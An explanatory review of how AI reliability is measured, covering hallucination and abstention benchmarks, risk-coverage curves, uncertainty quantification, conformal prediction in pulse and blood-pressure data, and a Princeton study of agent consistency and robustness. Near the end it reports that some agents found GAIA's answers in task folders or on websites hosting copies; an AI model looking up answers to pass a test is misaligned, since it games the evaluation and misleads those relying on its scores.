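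The hallucination rate is most useful to someone who has another source of answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit a system that sends unanswered questions to a search tool. Someone reading the answers needs to know what share of them are wrong, which neither measure gives directly. For Fable, that share is about 13% (12 out of 91), leaving aside partially correct answers.

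### Refusals, half-answers and impossible questions

A model that refuses every question is useless, but its hallucination rate is zero, the best possible. The third-lowest rate in the current results, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that probably knows very few of the answers and declines most of the questions it can't answer. The net score handles this better, because a model that refuses every question scores zero. When the test was new, though, zero would have placed fourth out of 36, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The leader now scores 67, so refusing everything has become a poor strategy.

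A model could also avoid penalties by giving vague, partially correct answers whenever it was unsure. Replying "25" when the answer is 24.8 adds nothing to the net score, just as abstaining does, and it gives a lower hallucination rate than a wrong answer would. An answer of 25 may be all a user needs for a rough estimate, but the right month without the day may be little help with a filing deadline.

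Every question in AA-Omniscience has exactly one answer, so it doesn't test how models handle questions that have none. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested this by giving 57 models 200 invented names of microbe species, with "NA" allowed for unknown species. About a third of the responses assigned a nonexistent microbe to a group anyway, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. A model that always replied "NA" would score perfectly on invented names, so the result means little without a check on real species.

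GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the invented names, although its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 81%. The prompts and tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that a model's tendency to abstain shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait. A model may detect an unfamiliar name more easily than an error in a date it has only partly learned.

### Reasoning and the missing premise

Other questions can't be answered because something is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The test contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions lack context, have unclear intent, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training. Asking for the missing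 fact or pointing out the false premise counts as abstaining. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer, and training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Given a problem with its key information removed, they often invented what was missing and solved the problem. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

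The model's reasoning often expressed doubt before it gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers biases them towards giving a definite one. They found that another family of models, Tülu 3, abstained less after the training stage that used such rewards. This supports Kalai's argument about incentives more directly than the leaderboards do, because the rewards are part of the model's training.

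The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and results were mixed when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. The researchers used a small language model to identify abstentions, and its labels matched those of human markers 88% of the time. A prompt describing when not to answer also raised abstention in both kinds of model, so some of the failure was due to the instructions.

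Later work suggests the same cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had an internal representation of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain, and it proposes a method to close that gap. The four reasoning models in Kalai's 2026 experiment abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at the higher penalties. Gemini 4's 4% rate of wrong guessing shows that very low rates are now possible on factual questions. It doesn't show whether the same models would notice that a problem lacks necessary information, such as the dog's weight in the earlier example.

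### Risk-coverage curves

Any single score assumes one fixed penalty for errors. A risk-coverage curve shows the whole range of trade-offs by plotting the share of answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of questions the system answers (the coverage). Statisticians also use "coverage" to mean how often a stated range contains the true value. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage in pattern recognition in 1970. It arises wherever a system can pass a case on, as when a malware detector sends an unfamiliar file to an analyst.

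To draw the curve, a tester ranks the answers by confidence and lowers the cut-off. Suppose a system answers 100 questions: 40 at 95% confidence (38 right), 30 at 80% (24 right), 20 at 55% (11 right) and 10 at 20% (2 right). The last three columns give the system's total score under different penalties for wrong answers.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong | Risk | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
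|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2 | 5% | 36 | **32** | **20** |
| 80% | 70% | 8 | 11% | 54 | **38** | −10 |
| 55% | 90% | 17 | 19% | **56** | 22 | −80 |
| 20% | 100% | 25 | 25% | 50 | 0 | −150 |

The best cut-off is 55% with a penalty of 1, 80% with a penalty of 3 and 95% with a penalty of 9, consistent with the thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A second system with the same 75% accuracy but no discrimination would have a risk of about 25% at every level of coverage, so abstaining would reduce the number of errors but would not make the remaining answers more reliable. The risk-coverage curve depends only on how the system ranks its answers, so recalibration that preserves the ranking does not change the curve, though it helps the user choose the right point on it.

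An evaluator who can't see a model's confidence can still roughly plot its error rate against the share of questions it answers, by changing the stated penalty for wrong answers and asking again. Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini. Under the ordinary prompt, it answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions, and 57% of those answers were wrong. When the prompt encouraged guessing, it answered 98.5%, and 78% were wrong. About one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have answered incorrectly.

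Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini answered 97% of the questions and got 79% of those wrong, almost the same error rate as GPT-5-mini had when it guessed. When both were encouraged to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the original comparison came from abstaining rather than from weaker knowledge.

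## Prediction sets and the kinds of uncertainty

An unsure system can return a short list of possible diagnoses, or a range such as 118 to 142 for a blood pressure, instead of giving one answer or none. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list or range contains the true answer. The many methods for producing such outputs are known as uncertainty quantification, and some of these methods also try to separate two sources of uncertainty.

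### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Someone who has watched a million tosses of a fair coin still has only a 50% chance of predicting the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge. A heart-rhythm model trained only on adults may make uncertain predictions about a child's pulse, and training it on children's recordings would reduce that uncertainty.

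Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the information available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, which would turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that measuring more about each case can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. Any figure for aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the inputs and kind of model the engineer chose.

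Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025) describes a learner that has ruled out all but two explanations, one predicting that the next outcome is certain to be yes and the other that it is certain to be no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradictory and proposes a replacement.

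Even with an agreed definition, a tester can't observe either kind of uncertainty. The expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q) for a forecast of p when the true chance is q, contains both. The first part comes from not knowing q, and the second is noise, which no forecaster can avoid. Suppose a model gives a patient a 95% chance of having an illness, when 60% of patients with the same readings have it. The first part is then 0.1225 and the second is 0.24. But the tester sees only whether that one patient is ill, which doesn't reveal the 60%. Averaging the score over many different patients estimates the total but not the size of each part.

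### Estimating uncertainty from disagreement

Most methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among several versions of a model. For an ensemble, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points. Suppose five networks estimate a patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) as 114, 118, 120, 122 and 126, and each predicts a noise variance of 64. The variance of the five estimates is 16, which serves as the epistemic part. Adding the average noise variance, 64, gives a total variance of 80, or a standard deviation of about 9.

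Dropout sampling takes less computation because it needs only one network. The engineer runs the same input many times, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the network's parameters and update it with the training data. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so engineers approximate the updated distribution, for example with a bell curve centred on the trained values.

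All these methods can miss an error that every version shares. Five networks trained on data from the same adults may agree closely on a wrong answer about a child. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jiménez and colleagues on artificial data, where the truth was known. In that experiment, methods of this family captured only part of the variation among retrained models and none of their bias.

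### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can give a coverage guarantee even if the model's own uncertainty figures are wrong. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, describe the usual version, which works with any trained model:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Score each case by how poorly the true answer fits the model's output. A simple score for labels is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
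3. Choose the coverage wanted, 1 − α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This corrected quantile is the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer and return all those at or below the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 20 held-out recordings and wants 90% coverage from a system that sorts pulse recordings into four rhythms. The threshold is the 19th-lowest score, because 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19. If the three highest scores are 0.58, 0.70 and 0.91, the threshold is 0.70, so the system returns every rhythm with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%.

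| New recording | Rhythm 1 | Rhythm 2 | Rhythm 3 | Rhythm 4 | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 1 |
| B | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 1 and 2 |
| C | 29% | 27% | 24% | 20% | Empty |

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the 20 held-out recordings and the new one could equally well have arrived in any order. The new recording's score is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. In 19 of them it is no higher than the threshold, so coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking the 18th score, because 18 is 90% of 20, would have given only 18/21, or 86%. In general, if no scores tie,

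1 − α ≤ P(true answer is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The model doesn't have to be accurate. A poor one gets the same coverage with longer lists.

The simple score gives recording C an empty set, even though the model is least sure about this recording. An empty set is always wrong because it leaves out the correct label. Harris and colleagues note that this score produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. A hospital could send recordings with empty sets to a cardiologist, or use a score based on the running total of the probabilities, which is meant to even out coverage between easy and hard cases.

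The same steps work for numerical predictions, with the size of the error as the score. If the 19th smallest error in predicted blood pressure is 21 mmHg, every patient gets a range of plus or minus 21 mmHg, however clear or noisy their signal. Dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation makes the width vary by patient. If the 19th smallest ratio is 1.8, a patient with a predicted standard deviation of 6 mmHg gets plus or minus 10.8 mmHg, and one with 14 mmHg gets plus or minus 25.2 mmHg.

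### Averages that hide failures

The 90% coverage is an average over all patients. If one patient in ten belongs to a group with only 60% coverage and the rest have 93.3%, overall coverage is still 90%. Ranges for patients in the smaller group miss four times in ten but carry the same 90% label as everyone else's. Engineers can restore the guarantee within each group by calculating a separate threshold for it, but each group then needs at least nine held-out cases for 90% coverage, and preferably many more. This helps only the groups that someone thought to separate.

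The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets. With only 20 held-out cases, the threshold has about a 1 in 14 chance of covering less than 80% of future cases. With 1,000, coverage will nearly always be within three percentage points of 90%.

Exchangeability fails if the hospital buys different sensors or starts treating different kinds of patients. Attackers can break it on purpose in malware detection, where researchers also use conformal methods.

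A tester who knows the true answers can count how often the sets or ranges contain them, overall and by subgroup. Harris and colleagues, for instance, suggest grouping recordings by signal quality. The tester also needs the average set size or range width, because a useless system can easily reach high coverage. A system that returns all four rhythms nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time has 90% coverage.

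The interval score combines coverage and width. For a 90% range, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, so lower is better. If the true pressure is 125, a range of 110–130 scores 20 and a range of 100–140 scores 40. If the true pressure is 135, the narrow range scores 120 and the wide one still scores 40. This is a proper scoring rule, so if a system's forecast is right, widening or narrowing its 90% range won't improve its average score.

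How narrow a range needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose systolic pressure is above 140. A 95% range of 142–158 supports treatment, while a range of 132–168 is a reason to measure again. If the first range has only 80% coverage, the doctor will be more confident in the treatment than the evidence justifies.

### QUMPHY's comparison of eight methods

QUMPHY, the European metrology project that produced Harris and colleagues' guide, ran a large test of such methods. Its *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) covers eight, including ensembles, dropout sampling, temperature scaling and conformal prediction. The researchers applied them to pulse signals, which smartwatches and finger clips record by shining light on the skin.

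In one task, two networks screened 25-second recordings for atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Isotonic regression is a flexible form of recalibration, and Venn-ABERS is a relative of conformal prediction that produces probabilities. These are some results for the larger network.

| Method | ECE, all recordings | ECE, without AF | ECE, with AF | AF recordings identified |
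|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.186 | 61% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 61% |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 46% |
| Venn-ABERS | 0.055 | 0.209 | 0.247 | 52% |

Isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE overall but raised it in both groups. QUMPHY's researchers conclude that these methods favour overall calibration and the more common class.

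That conclusion needs some care, because grouping recordings by their true condition makes even a perfectly calibrated system look miscalibrated. If the system gives 100 recordings an 80% chance of being free of AF, it looks 20 points underconfident on the 80 that are and 80 points overconfident on the other 20. Grouping by age or signal quality, which a doctor knows in advance, would be a fairer test of the probabilities. The last column is more worrying, because it shows that the ensemble identified fewer than half of the AF recordings after isotonic regression. The test recordings also came from only 24 people, five of them without AF, so results might differ for other patients.

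In the blood-pressure task, conformal prediction for the larger network's systolic ranges, which were meant to have 68% coverage, worked on familiar patients but failed on new ones.

| | Before conformal prediction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients also in the training data | 66% | 68% |
| New patients | 65% | 59% |

Systolic ranges meant to have 95% coverage stayed close to that target. The researchers suspect that the held-out patients and the test patients differed too much for exchangeability to hold. They couldn't rule out a fault in their implementation, so they drew no firm conclusion about new patients. The held-out set may also have provided little more information than 45 independent cases, because its 16,200 recordings came from 45 people and recordings of the same person resemble one another.

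Some of the same researchers later tested a blood-pressure network on four outside datasets. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) found that ensembles kept their accuracy better than dropout sampling, and that conformal prediction and temperature scaling improved the uncertainty estimates most consistently. The researchers used the interval score, which can improve through better interval widths even when coverage doesn't, so this result is compatible with QUMPHY's.

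The best method in QUMPHY's comparison depended on the task, the measure, and whether the researchers looked at the whole test set or parts of it.

### When the measures contradict one another

The choice of measure matters even more for numerical predictions, which have no standard equivalent of ECE. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 artificial datasets. They trained an ensemble on each dataset and then, for each measure, ranked the datasets by the ensemble's score. The proper scoring rules largely agreed with one another, and so did the measures that compare stated with actual frequencies, but the two groups sometimes gave opposite rankings on the real data.

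This ranking is weak evidence that the measures contradict each other, because some of the scores are in the units of the quantity predicted. A model of house prices in dollars will have a larger interval score than a model of shoe sizes, however good its ranges are. The next experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model before and after recalibration. For nearly every dataset and recalibration method, at least one measure improved and another got worse. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore report an improvement almost every time.

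To find out which measures to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues generated predictions with perfectly correct uncertainty and then distorted that uncertainty, for example by shrinking every standard deviation by 10%. They counted a change of at least 3% in a measure as detection. Most proper scoring rules failed to detect the shrinkage, but this is partly due to the 3% cut-off, since a proper score hardly changes when a forecast is only slightly wrong.

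Wibbeke and colleagues recommend expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which detected most of the damage and needs little tuning. ENCE groups cases by their predicted standard deviation, compares each group's predicted deviation with its typical error, and averages the gaps. For example, a group with a predicted deviation of 10 and a typical error of 12 has a gap of 20%. However, Harris and colleagues cite work showing that, for well-calibrated systems, ENCE rises with the square root of the number of groups. Wibbeke and colleagues also advise against trusting any of the measures on fewer than 500 to 1,000 cases.

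### Judging uncertainty by the decisions it improves

One way to resolve the contradictions is to judge uncertainty estimates by how useful they are for making decisions. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether each measure ranks models in the same order as the value of the decisions made with them. For yes-or-no decisions, the Brier score does so if every ratio between the losses from the two kinds of error is equally likely. Accuracy does so only if both errors cause the same loss. ECE doesn't do so for any set of losses.

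If missing a disease is nine times as harmful as treating a healthy person, doctors should treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 10%. A model that gives 60% when the true chance is 95% is off by 35 points, but the patient gets treated either way. An error of only 10 points does more harm if the model gives 5% when the true chance is 15%, because the patient then goes untreated.

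Schneider and colleagues propose that testers state which costs are plausible, weight each one and average the resulting losses. They tried this on a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and risks a penalty if it delivers too much or too little. They ranked models by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by actual earnings, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The median was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for the log score and 0.16 for two of the proposed measures. Even 0.16 is a weak relationship, and across repeated tests the results for the proposed measures ranged from slightly negative to about 0.4, so the study gives stronger evidence against ECE than for its replacements.

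*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) applies similar thinking to recalibration. Its method uses similar past cases to identify answers that are probably wrong, then lowers confidence in them so that people will check them. On two datasets of small images, it reduced confident errors while keeping ECE competitive with standard methods.

### Testing epistemic uncertainty directly

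Testers can measure epistemic uncertainty if many people label the same case. Paplhám and colleagues used a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. If 30 of 50 people call a blurry animal a cat, the tester can take q as 60% and calculate both parts of the Brier formula. The first part is the model's "regret", its extra error compared with the best possible forecast. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be highest where regret is highest.

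Researchers usually test such estimates indirectly, by checking whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar kinds of picture or whether labelling the most uncertain pictures and retraining improves the model. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by regret and by these usual tests. With the log score as the measure of error, the regret ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the retraining ranking, and 0.18 or 0.04 with the unfamiliar-picture ranking, depending on how unfamiliar the pictures were. Chance doesn't explain these low correlations, since repeating the regret test with different random starting points gave nearly the same ranking (correlation 0.93). A method that spots unfamiliar inputs well may therefore be poor at showing where the model is wrong about ordinary ones.

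An ordinary abstention test came much closer, with a correlation of 0.96. It needs only one label per case, so it might sometimes serve as a substitute. But on one set of tree photographs, the correlation fell to 0.25 for models trained on the full spread of human labels.

Human disagreement is also an imperfect stand-in for chance. The blurry animal either is a cat or isn't, so the 60% describes what people can make out in the photograph. A patient's future illness has only one outcome, and no number of labellers can determine q.

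*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a different direct test, "epistemic calibration", which checks whether a model's stated epistemic uncertainty matches how widely its predictions scatter around the truth. Hoarau proves that it is stricter than ordinary calibration and finds that methods with about equally good predictions differ substantially on it.

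## Consistency and robustness of AI agents

Calibration, abstention and prediction sets concern a single output. An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as finding a booking, checking the refund policy and issuing the refund, and it may act differently the next time someone makes the same request. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models and measured this variation separately from accuracy.

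### Four dimensions from safety engineering

The researchers found four concerns that recur in industries where failures can kill people, including aviation, nuclear power and car making: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Flight-critical software and reactor shutdown systems must be consistent, doing the same thing every time. Car makers check robustness by testing how a vehicle responds to failed sensors and bad weather. Nuclear engineers pursue predictability by listing the ways a plant can fail and estimating how likely each one is. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours reflects safety in the narrow sense of limiting the harm a failure does.

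These industries can define reliability as the probability of working without failure because they know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will run under. None of this is settled for agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, and it may encounter any web page or tool. Rabanser and colleagues therefore present their twelve metrics as a working substitute for a formal definition. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

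| Dimension | Metric | What the tester compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of the same task |
| | Action mix | The types of action in each run |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and tool calls in each run |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy with and without changes of format |
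| | Prompt | Accuracy with the original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | Severity of the violations that did occur |

### Two agents with the same accuracy

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and finds p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The task then scores

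(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula is a rescaled version of the chance that two runs agree. That chance can't fall below 50%, which becomes 0, and full agreement becomes 1.

Suppose agent A always solves the same eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two, while agent B solves each of the ten tasks 80% of the time.

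| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Solves a task at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Solves a task in all five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

A company could give agent A's two failing tasks to staff, but any of agent B's tasks might fail on any given day.

The last two rows are widely used measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in every one of k attempts. If each run is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chances for one task are

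pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester calculates these for each task and then averages the results. Applying the formula to agent A's overall accuracy instead would give 0.8⁵, or 33%, when the right answer is 80%.

Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Pass^k suits customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer. Sierra, the company that built one of the benchmarks in the Princeton study, introduced pass^k for this purpose. Consistent failure raises outcome consistency but not pass^k, so an agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1 and a pass^k of 0.

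### The other formulas

Agents can reach the same result by different routes. Suppose an agent searches, reads and books in one run, but reads, searches and books in the next. A metric that compares only the mix of actions gives 1, because the mix is identical. To compare order, the tester counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Here two replacements across three actions give 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Order can matter even when both runs succeed. If an agent sometimes charges a credit card before checking stock, an interruption between the two steps may leave a customer charged for something the shop doesn't have.

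To score how consistently an agent uses resources, the tester divides the standard deviation of the cost across runs by the average cost, does the same for time and tool calls, and averages the three results. The score is e raised to the negative of that average, so an average of 0.3 gives a score of about 0.74.

Each robustness metric is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it

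If rewording the instructions cuts an agent's accuracy from 80% to 68%, its prompt robustness is 0.85, the ratio of the second accuracy to the first. The researchers cap this ratio at 1, so a chance drop in accuracy lowers the score, but a chance gain can't raise it above 1. Because the ratio compares averages, an agent that fails five tasks it previously passed and passes five it previously failed still scores 1.

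Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with one, the researchers take the worst violation and give it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight. Then

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

An agent that deletes a customer's records in one task out of 100 and otherwise behaves perfectly has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0. Its safety score is therefore 0.99, the same as that of an agent that commits a minor breach in four tasks out of 100. Averaging safety with the other dimensions would obscure the deletion even more, so the researchers report safety separately from the overall score. The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only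 by the Brier metric.

### How the researchers disturbed the agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, a simulated airline customer makes a request, such as changing a flight, and a program checks whether the agent left the booking database in the right state. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others had faults. For example, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbade it to cancel, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench.

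The researchers planned five runs of each task. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so most of the variation in those models came from the computing itself. They acknowledge that using zero temperature may overstate reliability, since an agent may need a higher temperature to perform best.

To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. For the environment test, they changed details such as the names of data fields and the format of dates, so that a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". To simulate faults, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25% and refusals for too many requests 20%. The rest were network failures and damaged responses.

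After each task, the agent reviewed the record of its actions and rated its confidence that it had succeeded. A language model judged the severity of violations, which adds another possible source of error.

### What they found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. On 25 November 2026, the newest model on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, was still Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May. The findings therefore cover models from March 2024 to May 2026 and may not hold for later ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

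Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show the progress on τ-bench between two OpenAI models released four months apart.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 |
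| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration and discrimination improved a lot, but outcome consistency hardly changed. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an overall reliability of only 0.79, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Princeton reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable there than its predecessors. GAIA's open-ended questions may give agents more ways to fail than an airline's fixed set of tools does.

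Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Across the two benchmarks, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Resource use was also hard to predict. GAIA's resource scores of 0.54 to 0.77 imply that time, cost and tool calls for identical requests typically varied by a quarter to three-fifths of their average.

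Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79% of questions correctly but had the lowest AUROC on that benchmark, 0.57, so its confidence was little help in identifying its wrong answers. On τ-bench, using the agents' confidence to decide which tasks to hand to staff would mostly have worked no better than choosing at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had some modest ability to identify their own failures.

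Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives these robustness scores:

| | Average of 15 agents | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Prompt | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The typical agent lost almost a fifth of its accuracy when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Tool faults barely affected any agent except the one that scored 0.62. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a server failure seems more serious than a typo. On τ-bench, most leading models handled rewording well. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that an airline's small set of valid actions limits the effect of a misreading, while on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead the agent to a different web search.

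However, the fault test was less severe than the prompt test, which reworded every instruction from start to finish. It was also milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiments worked this way, a fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls, and an agent that made ten calls had about an 81% chance of seeing no fault at all, so near-perfect scores would be weak evidence that agents handle failures well.

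Some rewordings also changed the task. One sample version of a GAIA question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower asks directly for the population of Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. A sample airline request changes three checked bags to three bags in total, although it uses a stronger style of rewording than the main results did. An agent that then booked something different might have been following its instructions correctly.

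### An error in the consistency score

The February 2026 preprint used a different formula for outcome consistency, and four readers (Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado) independently noticed that it was wrong. The formula divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1. The researchers had estimated the variance with a standard small-sample adjustment, which multiplies it by 5/4 when there are five runs. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the software raised to zero, whether the agent had solved the task four times in five or only twice.

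Princeton attributes the error to the small-sample adjustment, but removing that alone would not have fixed it. Without the adjustment, the variance of pass-or-fail results is exactly p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The original formula divided the variance by that same quantity, so any task with both passes and failures would still have scored 1 − 1, or zero. The corrected formula works because it also divides by 1/4 instead, the largest variance possible at any success rate.

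Under the old formula, the score was the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. In March 2026, Princeton listed a τ-bench agent with 78.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.50, because its runs agreed on 13 of the 26 tasks. Under the corrected formula, a task with five runs scores 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two, so the same results would give a score between 0.52 and 0.68.

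*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that accompanied the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. The corrected formula accounts for only part of the rise, because the researchers also tested newer models and apparently made fewer runs. The current τ-bench accuracies of 60.3% and 79.5% match 47 and 62 successes out of 78, which would be three runs of 26 tasks, but match no number of successes out of 130, the total for five runs. If there were three runs, GPT-5.2 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on six tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on five.

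Testing an agent with fewer runs makes it look more consistent. An agent with a 50% chance of success in every run should score zero for consistency, but three runs will all agree a quarter of the time by chance. Its average score would be 0.33 with three runs and 0.20 with five. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs therefore cannot be compared without an adjustment.

While preparing the final version, the researchers also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. The folder that held each question also held its answer, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went to websites with copies of the answers. An agent that looks up the answers will score well on both accuracy and consistency. Other faults lowered agents' scores, such as a missing software component that caused every task with a certain kind of spreadsheet to fail. The researchers fixed these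 problems and blocked the common websites that host the answers.

### Reliability and capability

Across the 15 agents Princeton scored, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability, or 0.76 on GAIA alone. This gives some support to the view that separate reliability tests are unnecessary because better models will become reliable anyway.

Much of this correlation comes from how the researchers built the overall score. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so its predictability score equals its accuracy. Predictability is one of three parts of the overall score, but it accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in reliability that goes with higher accuracy.

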